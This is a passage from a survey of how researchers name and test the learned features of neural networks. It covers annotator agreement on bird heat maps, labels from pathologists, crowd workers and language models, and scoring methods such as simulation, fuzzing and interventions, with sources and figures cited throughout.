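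This causes a problem when a new photograph arrives. No one has sorted its heat maps, and the number of the active x-feature is not enough to determine the name. In the example, "eye" would be the best guess for feature 1 and would be right six times out of ten. Someone would have to look at each new map or train another classifier to assign maps to concepts, and that classifier could make mistakes. The xACT plan to have experts describe each x-feature once therefore needs high feature-to-concept purity.

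Both purities also depend on how finely people sort. An annotator who put every map in one group called "bird" would get a feature-to-concept purity of 1, and an annotator who made a separate group for every map would get a concept-to-feature purity of 1. Concept-to-feature purity can also be high because one x-feature produced most of the maps. The northern fulmar had the highest, 0.90, but it had only 73 maps for 60 photographs. If a single x-feature had produced 60 of those maps, the purity would have been at least 0.82 however the annotators had sorted them. The study reports no chance level for comparison.

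### Whether people agree

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues separately measured how much each pair of annotators agreed on which maps to name, how to group them, and what to call the groups.

To measure agreement on which maps to name, they divided the number of maps that both people named by the number that at least one named. The average was 0.79.

The researchers first compared groups by the maps they contained, ignoring the names. The 2019 workshop version of *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with two annotators who had 56 named maps in common. One had groups called "wing", "beak", "head", "head and wing" and "eye". The other had "open wing", "lower body", "beak", "nose" and "eye". A one-to-one matching pairs each group with at most one of the other annotator's groups, so that the pairs share as many maps as possible. Here it paired "wing" with "open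 wing" (23 shared maps), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7). These pairs account for 42 of the 56 maps, so the agreement is 0.75.

The second method allows one group to match several smaller ones. "Wing" can then match both "open wing" and "lower body", and the second annotator's "eye" can match the first annotator's "eye", "head" and "head and wing". This matches 54 of the 56 maps, an agreement of 0.96. The two annotators disagreed mostly about how finely to divide the bird.

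Over all species and pairs, agreement was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 when groups could split. The lowest one-to-one agreement for any pair was 0.52, on the green-tailed towhee. These figures are high, but neither method corrects for chance. If two people each sort maps at random into two groups, the better of the two one-to-one matchings always covers at least half of the maps. Allowing groups to split is even more lenient. An annotator who put all the maps in one group would agree perfectly with everyone, because that group could be split to match theirs.

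Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups first, then compared the words. They counted two names as exactly compatible if they meant the same thing, so "beak" and "nose" passed. Even so, only 57% of the maps in one-to-one matches had compatible names, and the figure was 53% when groups could split. They conclude that the meanings of the labels are "not exactly consistent across annotators and should not be trusted".

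The figures rose to 98% and 97% under a looser standard that requires one name to cover only part of the other. But this standard counts "wing" as a match for "wing and eye", so it mainly rules out contradictions, such as "tail" and "wing", and names too vague to compare, such as "multiple parts captured".

| Species | Concept-to-feature purity | Feature-to-concept purity | Agreement, one-to-one | Agreement, with splitting | Same meaning, one-to-one |
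|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Northern fulmar | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Black-capped vireo | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Laysan albatross | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Common tern | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

The network supposedly recognised the vireo by "eye" in 88% of cases. The annotators grouped the vireo's maps in much the same way, but their names had the same meaning for only 35% of the matched maps, and one pair of annotators agreed on none. Another person's summary of the same photographs could easily have had a different word at the top, which might have led a developer to a different conclusion.

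Part of the difference comes from how people read a heat map. One annotator may consider only the brightest spot and write "eye", while another includes the dimmer area around it and writes "head and wing". Clearer instructions might reduce this disagreement, but they would not show which label is closer to what the network uses.

Of the maps that at least one person in a pair had named, both had named 79%. Of those, 78% were in matching groups, and 57% of the matched maps had names with the same meaning. Multiplying these three measures gives a rough overall agreement rate of 35%.

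### Five people, twelve species

Five annotators form ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one person with unusual habits affects four of them. The photographs come from a single dataset, and birds are an easy subject in one respect, because everyone has words for eyes, wings and tails. People naming what a network detects in a tissue sample or a strategy game would have fewer everyday words to use. Their agreement could be lower, or higher if they shared a professional vocabulary.

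Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues extended the work to two recognition tasks in *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021). They call each combination of concepts that accounts for a classification a "recognition reason", and they summarise a network by how often each reason occurs. Participants produced a small number of concepts that were sufficient for explanation, and their concepts, and therefore their summaries, agreed significantly. This conclusion about coverage is more favourable than the one in 2018, when most annotators could completely name fewer than half of the explanations.

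The names also apply only to the one explanation network trained for each species. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that when researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same data, some features match closely and have similar explanations, but others have no real counterpart, and many of these are interpretable too. If explanation networks behave the same way, retraining one could make some of its names useless and produce new features that need names. The bird study doesn't test this.

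### Later evidence on human labels

Few later studies have repeated the central comparison, in which several people name the same learned features from scratch and researchers compare the results. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, came close. They asked crowd workers to name 908 features of an image network in one or two words, or to answer "NA" if they had no name. They assigned five workers to each feature, but compared the workers' names with automatically assigned ones, not with each other.

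Their design, unlike the bird study's, included 92 random items, whose images and highlighted regions came from unrelated features. Items like these can show how readily people name a meaningless collection, and without them it is hard to know how many of the bird concepts are real. However, Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded workers who answered "NA" to almost every naming question, which removes only the people most reluctant to give a name, so the most imaginative remain.

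Another way to measure agreement is to have people rate each other's names. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for concepts they had extracted from text to build into a language model. Nine people saw only lists of words that were unusually common in passages about a concept, and wrote a name for each list. They rated 55% of the lists they saw as a recognisable concept, 27% as borderline and 17% as noise. For 34 of the 100 concepts, people then rated names that others had written, without knowing where the names came from. The human names scored 3.50 out of 5 on average, while names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how they were chosen. One person's name usually made sense to another, but 37% of the ratings were 3 or lower.

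Agreement is higher when people only have to accept or reject a description. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people independently judged whether descriptions of 40 sparse autoencoder features were plausible enough to pass, and they gave the same verdict on 37. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.826, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they chose a relation label for the descriptions, they agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.576. High agreement on whether a given description is acceptable is only weak evidence that two people would have written the same one.

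Agreement figures also depend on how a study treats doubtful cases. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), annotators assigned cancer types to regions in a map of a pathology network's activations, and could enter "???" when unsure. The agreement measures exclude those entries. The bird study similarly compared groups only for maps that both people had named. This is reasonable for measuring whether names match, but cases left unnamed never lower the score.

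Giving everyone the same list of words would remove differences such as "beak" and "nose", but not all disagreement. In the bird dataset, annotators marked 312 attributes on individual photographs, and researchers often replace these labels with one set of attributes per species. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), the two sets of labels agree in only about 82% to 84% of cases, and dropping the annotations that people were unsure of barely raises agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since a bird facing the camera, for example, hides its tail.

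A short common vocabulary also makes labels less specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels, averaging three words each, that people wrote for 722 features of language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Even if two annotators agreed on all 101, a reader could not use the labels to tell those features apart. On average, knowing a feature's label narrows it down to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. Some features that share a label are in different layers of the network, so they cannot simply be duplicates.

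## Who writes the descriptions: experts, crowds and language models

The bird annotators needed no special training, but describing the features of a network that analyses tissue samples requires a pathologist, whose time is expensive. No group of people is likely to describe every feature of a large sparse autoencoder. Researchers have therefore also turned to crowd workers, logical reasoning and language models. Descriptions from these sources differ in cost, vocabulary and how much knowledge of the subject they reflect.

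### Pathologists and chess players

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a pathology foundation model, a large network that converts patches of tissue images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. About 10,000 of the autoencoder's 40,960 features are active on more than 0.1% of patches.

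Two pathologists described features by looking at the patches that activated each one most strongly and naming the common pattern in standard medical terms, such as "dense lymphocytes" for a crowd of immune cells. For subtler features, they also looked at artificial images. An image generator produced versions of the same patch as the researchers raised one feature and kept the others fixed, so the pathologists could see what changed.

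The second step helped distinguish two features that a classifier used to predict, from images of lung cancer, whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The patches where each feature was strongest showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow of a gland. In the generated images, raising the first feature added hobnailed glands and the tissue around them, while raising the second mostly changed the cells that line the glands. However, the generator is also a trained network, and it might draw two things together because they usually occur together in tissue.

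Kim and colleagues present hobnailing as a previously unrecognised sign of EGFR mutations that still needs validation in other patients. Across 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, so they account for about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. If the finding holds up, it shows a new link between hobnailing and the mutation, but the term itself was already established. The pathologists were asked to use standard terminology, so they had little room to propose a new term.

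Ten thousand features are a lot for two experts to label. At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Expert labels can also repeat. In the study's chart of features across cancer types, "glandular tumor", "tumor with fibrosis" and "tumor in cribriform pattern" each appear twice.

Some of the most useful labels were for defects. Five features responded to tissue folds, which are accidents of slide preparation. Kim and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds coincided with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds coincided with tumours. The classifier found 61% of the tumours at first, and it found 95% after the researchers set the fold features to zero.

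In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) asked two pathologists a simpler question about features from images of colorectal tissue: whether a panel of images showed a single thing. The pathologists thought so for 82% of the panels. A program had already sorted the features by how specific they were to one diagnosis. The pathologists saw a single thing in all 50 features that the program had classed as having a single meaning, but also in 32 of the 38 it had classed as polysemantic. Most of these 32 features showed a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses. The pathologists could recognise the pattern, but the program's sorting was based only on the diagnoses.

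Experts can also supply the words without looking at any features. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used prostate samples on which three pathologists per sample had outlined nine tissue patterns. They retrained a sparse autoencoder so that a small number of its features would predict how many of the three had outlined each pattern at each spot. They named a feature after a pattern if it remained a predictor of that pattern after training.

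This procedure named 69 of 2,048 features after six patterns, including 24 for sieve-like (cribriform) glands. The other three patterns were too rare to model reliably. The named features clearly affect how the network grades the cancer. Removing the features for one grade pattern eliminated 49% to 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features. But the procedure can find only what the pathologists outlined. Because the outlines also reshaped the features during retraining, the procedure falls between labelling features after training and building concepts into the network.

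The clearest case of new knowledge comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the internal activations of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, for concepts that were new to people but teachable. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters and measured what the grandmasters learned. However, a grandmaster who has learned a concept might play better in the positions it covers without being able to name it in a way that tells another player what to look for.

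### Learning from crowd captions

Crowd workers cost less than pathologists, and a program trained on their captions can write new ones. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built such a program, MILAN, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They chose about 20,000 units from seven image networks. For each unit, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three crowd workers per unit described what the regions had in common, which produced 60,000 captions.

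Hernandez and colleagues then trained two models on the captions. One estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set of regions $E$ with the words $d$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. To describe a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely captions and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2$$

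The second term favours captions that would be unusual for other units. Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals. The caption "animals" might have a probability of 0.04 for these regions and 0.02 in general, while "grass near animals" might have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.0001. The first term alone would favour "animals". With both terms, "animals" scores −2.44 and "grass near animals" scores −1.66, so MILAN picks the longer caption.

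Hernandez and colleagues compared descriptions from MILAN and network dissection with human captions for four networks that they had left out of training, using a measure of similarity in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and network dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN could describe a unit as responding to "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in network dissection's fixed list. It did badly on things that its training captions hadn't covered. For example, people described one unit as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN called it "noodle dishes".

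The descriptions were still good enough for searching a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had their class name printed in a corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers didn't use such images to decide how many units to delete. They also searched classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces for units that respond to faces. They found 142, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the original photographs, so blurring did not stop the networks from learning to detect faces.

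### Descriptions written by language models

Later systems use a general language model that has already learned to describe things, so they don't need a special set of captions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives a typical procedure. For each feature, the researchers took the 20 images that activated it most and picked the five least alike, so that the description wouldn't be based on near-duplicates. They gave these to MedGemma 27B, a medical model that accepts images and text, along with the type of scan, its orientation, the body part and the patients' demographics, and the model wrote a description of the concept.

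The researchers did this for the 100 features that scored highest on a measure of having a single meaning, and ordinary features are probably harder to describe. The background information helps the model, but it could also lead to a plausible description, such as "chest scans of older men", that is not based on the images.

For a language model's features, the examples are pieces of text. The prompt in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) lists tokens that produce similar activations in one layer, the tokens the model predicts next, and up to four example sentences, each cut off at the token in question. The prompt describes the predicted tokens as secondary evidence for an early layer but gives them heavy weight for a late one. It also forbids labelling a group merely as an unknown concept. A language model that can't decline to label a group, as the bird annotators could, will probably give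 a meaningless group of tokens a sensible-looking name.

A fluent model may also know less about a subject than its prose suggests. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked leading language models to explain chess moves and scored each explanation by how well its motifs carried over to new positions. The models did surprisingly poorly, often describing what was visible on the board instead of a reusable idea. Their average score nearly tripled with a method called BinProp, which looks for properties that appear in the play after one move but not after another. Press and Golubev explained moves rather than features inside a network, but the pathologists also learned more from a comparison than from strong examples alone, so descriptions of features might improve if the prompt included contrasting cases.

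Another approach is to give the language model words that experts already use. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses 989 terms collected from the captions of teaching videos in which pathologists name what they see. The paper's system, SCOPE, explains how a classifier distinguishes one group of tissue slides from another. It approximates the network's representation of a slide as a sum of the vectors for a few terms, and calculates how much each term contributes to the classification. A language model then turns the strongest terms into a short text.

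Lazard and colleagues compared these texts with reference descriptions curated by pathologists for 11 tissue classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, SCOPE's texts scored 0.50 and texts based on random terms scored 0.09. An older method, which rates each term separately by its similarity to the image, scored only 0.11 because many unrelated terms get high similarity ratings for the same image. Both SCOPE and the older method had the same 989 terms to choose from and a language model to write the text, so a well-written description can still be based on poorly chosen terms.

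### Labels from logical reasoning

MILAN and language models are themselves opaque, so a reader cannot follow how they arrived at a description. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, avoid this problem with concept induction, which they apply to a network that classifies scenes. They give a reasoning program lists of the objects in two sets of images, those that activate a neuron and those that don't, along with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The program searches the hierarchy for a class that covers objects in the first set but not in the second.

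Suppose the images that activate a neuron contain an oak, a pine and a palm, and the images that don't activate it contain a car and a lawn. The hierarchy places the first three objects under "tree", so "tree" fits. "Plant" covers them too, but it also covers the grass of the lawn, so the program rejects it. Every step follows from the hierarchy and the lists of objects, so a reader can trace the choice and dispute a particular step.

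The hierarchy relates two million classes to one another, far more than the 1,825 concepts in network dissection. But the program relies on lists of objects, so if a neuron responds to a colour or texture that nobody recorded, the program will miss it or label the neuron with an object that happens to have it. Dalal and colleagues give each label an error margin, which indicates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to show the labelled thing.

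The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the reasoning program and had crowd workers judge the results. The workers rated explanations written by humans best. They found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from concept induction, although concept induction's reasoning is the easiest of the three to check.

### Choosing the names first

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) use a method called language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which starts with the words, whereas the usual approach is to find a feature and then look for words to describe it. For each class of image, the language model GPT-4o mini generates 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove generic phrases, near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.

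The next step uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. The researchers draw a small red circle at one location in an image, have CLIP compare the result with each phrase, and repeat this across a grid of locations. The results form a table $S$ with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. If $A$ holds the classifier's activations at the same locations, LAD finds the non-negative matrix $W$ that minimises

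$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A-SW^\top\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations in the classifier, named after the corresponding phrase. The classifier doesn't change. For a new image, LAD no longer needs CLIP. It calculates how much of each named pattern is needed to rebuild the classifier's activations, and these amounts are the explanation.

Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 classes of ImageNet by inserting and deleting the most important patterns and measuring how the classifier's performance changed. LAD scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE, an earlier method whose patterns have no names, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When the researchers let training choose the values in $S$ instead of taking them from CLIP, LAD's insertion score fell slightly, to 0.942, but its deletion score fell to 0.507. On retinal photographs, LAD had the best deletion score, 0.954 compared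 with 0.863 for FACE.

The phrases thus help find patterns the classifier depends on, but these scores don't show that the names are correct. If CLIP had confused "pointy ears" with "green eyes", swapping their columns in $S$, LAD would have found the same two patterns with their names swapped, and every score would have been the same.

LAD is also limited by its list of phrases. A language model asked for visible signs of COVID-19 in a chest X-ray is unlikely to propose a printed letter. Without that phrase, LAD would have to describe the X-ray network's reliance on the letter in phrases about lungs. Concept induction could in principle identify this reliance if someone had listed the letter among the contents of the images.

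### What people still write

People still do some of the naming in research on language models. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another while a language model responds to a prompt. Each graph contains too many features to read one by one, so the researchers grouped related features by hand and named the groups. In a graph for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one group stands for Texas and another for saying the name of a capital. To form a group, a researcher has to decide which differences between features don't matter for that prompt. Descriptions of the individual features don't determine this choice, and another researcher might group the features differently, as the bird annotators did with heads and wings.

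Automated systems also depend on earlier human work. MILAN needed captions from crowd workers, SCOPE takes its vocabulary from pathologists' teaching videos, and concept induction relies on a hierarchy derived from a volunteer-written encyclopedia. With automation, each additional description takes little effort, but automation alone doesn't provide words for something nobody has described before.

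The case for experts is strongest where a wrong label could do harm. A pathologist may recognise a fold as a defect or know that one pattern occurs in several diagnoses, and can be asked to justify a label afterwards. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that European rules emphasise human oversight of high-risk systems. Labels would add little to that oversight if no doctor had checked them. But pathologists often disagree about some patterns, such as cribriform glands, so a label from one expert may still be wrong even though that expert is responsible for it.

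The argument for using language models is that they can describe every feature in a network and apply the same instructions to each, whereas people get tired and differ in how finely they divide categories. However, a flaw in a prompt can affect every label that a model writes with it, rather than just the one set that a careless annotator would spoil.

Researchers can combine experts and language models, because a decision may depend on only a few features. Kim and colleagues examined a network that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. In over 80% of the images that the network had classified as tumour, removing the five most influential features changed the result to normal. The five may differ from image to image, but pathologists would still have far fewer than 10,000 features to check. A language model could draft descriptions for all 10,000, and the pathologists could concentrate on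 the ones that most affect decisions. It would be safer for them to write their own labels before seeing the drafts, since they might otherwise accept a plausible description they would not have written themselves.

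## How a description of a feature can be wrong

A description, whether written by a pathologist or a language model, is usually based on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Those inputs can't show what the feature does at weaker activations, or how often the described thing appears without activating it. Testing the description requires evidence of both.

### Recall and precision

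Say that a feature fires when its activation is above some chosen threshold. The recall of a label is the share of inputs containing the labelled thing on which the feature fires. Its precision is the share of firings in which the labelled thing is present. If a share $p$ of all inputs contains the thing, and the feature fires on a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{recall}=r,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

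Suppose an annotator labels a feature "eye". Eyes are visible in 5% of images, and the feature fires on 80% of those and on 10% of the rest. In 1,000 images, it fires on 40 of the 50 with an eye and on 95 of the 950 without one. The recall is 80%, but only 40 of the 135 firings, or about 30%, are on images with an eye, so a reader who took each firing to mean "eye" would usually be wrong.

Precision also depends on the images used to measure it. If half of them showed eyes, the same feature with the same threshold would have a precision of 89%. Precision measured on portraits is therefore a poor guide to the label's precision on street scenes.

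Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four labels for this neuron. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" and "precision" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.)

| Label | Recall: neuron fires when the thing is present | Precision: thing is present when the neuron fires | Overlap (IoU) |
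|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A label that is too narrow has poor precision, and one that is too broad has poor recall. Looking only at pictures that activate the neuron measures precision alone, so a broad label like "animal" gets a perfect score. The bird annotators saw only heat maps of active x-features, so their task would not have revealed names that were too broad.

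Many formulas for scoring descriptions similarly fail to detect some errors. Oikarinen and colleagues took labels that fitted their neurons and made them less accurate in two ways. They either removed the label from a random half of the inputs it applied to, or added it to random other inputs until it covered twice as many. A useful score should drop in both cases. Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the area under the precision–recall curve, and IoU, which network dissection uses.

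Most of the failures happen because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages and has a perfect label. Doubling the label's coverage adds 100 passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Accuracy falls from 100% to 99.9%, which is easy to miss, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features are hard to evaluate with the weaker scores because training pushes these features to fire rarely.

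### Error margins for scene labels

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured how often neurons in a scene classifier fire on pictures that don't contain the thing named in their label. The labels came from concept induction, the logical method that searches a hierarchy of classes. For each label, the researchers collected pictures of the labelled thing from Google Images, counted how many activated the neuron, and did the same for pictures of other things. They repeated the count with thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's highest recorded activation.

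| Label | Neurons that must fire | Thing present, any activation | Thing absent, any activation | Absent, above 20% | Absent, above 40% | Absent, above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 1 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Buffet | 1 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Skyscraper | 1 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper | 4 together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

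The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a road, fires at least weakly on 95.5% of pictures that show one, but also on 85% of pictures that don't. At that threshold, the label is nearly useless. The label "skyscraper" fits a group of four neurons better than it fits a single one. Requiring all four to fire together cuts false firings from 55% to 13%, though it misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers.

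Dalal and colleagues call the percentages for absent things "error margins", and they take the 12.4% for "buffet" to mean that at most about 12% of detections are wrong. This confuses $f$, the share of images without a buffet on which the neuron passes the 20% threshold, with the share of detections that are wrong. If buffets appear in 1% of images, then in 1,000 images the neuron passes the threshold on about 123 without a buffet and on at most 8 with one, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

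The margins also change with the images. On 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the dataset on which the classifier had learned scenes, the 20% margin for "buffet" rose from 12% to 26% and the one for "cross walk" from 7% to 16%. Others fell, including the one for "building", from 12% to 5%. Of 132 combinations of label and threshold, 72 had significantly lower margins on the new photographs. Dalal and colleagues then ran a combined test, but only on the combinations that had already passed, so its very small p-value adds little evidence.

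### Predicting activations from the description

A stricter test asks how strongly a feature will respond, as well as whether it will. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the standard version for language models to work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. A second language model, the simulator, receives the description and a text, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. A program then correlates the predictions $\hat a_t$ with the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens:

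$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves $r$ unchanged, so the score is unaffected by errors in overall scale. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

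A low score can come from a bad description, a neuron that no short description fits, or a weak simulator. High scores are ambiguous too, because a rule that ignores the description can earn one, as Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, stores examples as 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation. Across 500 features, the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating snippets. Chen's rule predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others for every feature, and it reached an average correlation of 0.73.

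Cutting passages at random points removes this cue. On passages cut this way, a commercial scoring model averaged 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. The gap between these scores is better evidence about the descriptions than either 0.73 or 0.33 alone, and shuffling takes little extra work.

Tigges and colleagues weighted errors by how much they affect the network's predictions. They switched off a neuron in a Qwen model, which makes the predictions worse, and then inserted the activations that a simulator had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A description could pass this test and still be wrong about weak activations, which affect the predictions less but may well turn up when a person browses examples.

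### Telling activating inputs from the rest

Detection and fuzzing are simpler tests in which a judge, usually a language model, answers yes or no. In detection, the judge reads a description and a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description.

A judge using descriptions from Tigges and colleagues could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95% of the time. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on tennis, the label "sport" will do almost as well as "tennis", because few random passages mention any sport. A passage about football would show that "sport" is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to methods that use hard negatives, which are similar passages that don't activate the neuron, along with activating examples that the writer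 of the description hasn't seen.

People can also judge descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and predicted whether each feature would fire on a single passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with three missed firings and no false alarms. This is good evidence that the descriptions are meaningful to readers with the right training. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical features. The sample is also small. If the true false-alarm rate were 18%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false alarms in fifteen non-activating passages. For a feature that fires on 1% of passages, that rate would mean that most predicted firings were wrong.

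Fuzzing can also be passed without reading the description, by counting marks. Chen reconstructed the marks in 1,001 tests stored on Neuronpedia and found that non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones. A rule given the number of marks on the non-activating examples, which answered "yes" whenever an example had a different number, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

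The result is a reason not to quote a fuzzing score of 84% as a measure of how good the descriptions are. It doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the cue, the score of the model whose results were re-examined hardly changed. There is also no sign so far that published rankings of features are wrong.

When a description fails, its score doesn't show what to fix. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the cause, which compares descriptions from three language models and has a person inspect selected cases. The description may be wrong, for instance if it names a topic when the feature responds to misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Or the feature itself may be the problem, because it fires on a jumble of inputs or shares one concept arbitrarily with another feature. Rewriting the description helps only in the first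 case. Agreement among the three models is some evidence that a description is right, but the models may have learned the same biases, so the tool also uses several scoring methods.

### Changing the feature

A description can correctly predict every time a feature fires and still leave out how the feature affects the network's output. To check for this, researchers use the description to predict an effect, for example that a model will mention snow more often when a "snow" feature is stronger. They run the model as usual and again with the feature raised or set to zero, then compare the outputs. Changing a few random features by a similar amount gives a baseline, as when Zafeiriou and colleagues removed random sets of features from the prostate network.

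Feldhus and Kopf regard tests of this kind as the most rigorous, and an example from Anthropic shows what they can add. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John at all. Someone using that description to predict the effect of switching the neuron off would look for the wrong change.

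Intervening on a feature can also fail to show whether its label is right. If several features have the same effect, removing one may change nothing even though its label is correct. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Raising a feature far above its normal range can also produce behaviour that never occurs otherwise. And if a model talks more about snow when the feature is stronger, that supports a claim about the feature's effect but does not show what normally activates it.

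Researchers can also change the input instead of the feature. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the neurons respond to something in the descriptions. But because every new text fits the description, the method can't show what else makes a neuron fire. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

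### Checking the tests against known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary feature, so it is hard to tell which tests of a description are reliable. To address this, Schwettmann and colleagues created a benchmark called FIND in 2023. They built artificial functions that resemble parts of a network and wrote down what each one does. The method being tested feeds inputs to a function, observes the outputs and produces a description, which the researchers compare with the true one. A language model that chose its own experiments could sometimes work out a function's structure, but its descriptions tended to capture the overall behaviour and miss local details, such as an exception that applies only to a narrow range of inputs. A method that succeeds on FIND may still fail on a real network, whose features may be unlike any function a person would think to program.

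Some neurons in real networks have a known function. In a classifier's final layer, each neuron produces the score for one class, so its correct label is the name of that class. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test which scoring methods rank correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1. When they calculated it on a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random ones, as several well-known studies of language models had done, the average dropped to 0.66. Oversampling the strongest activations makes a test less sensitive to labels that are too broad.

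### The interpretability illusion

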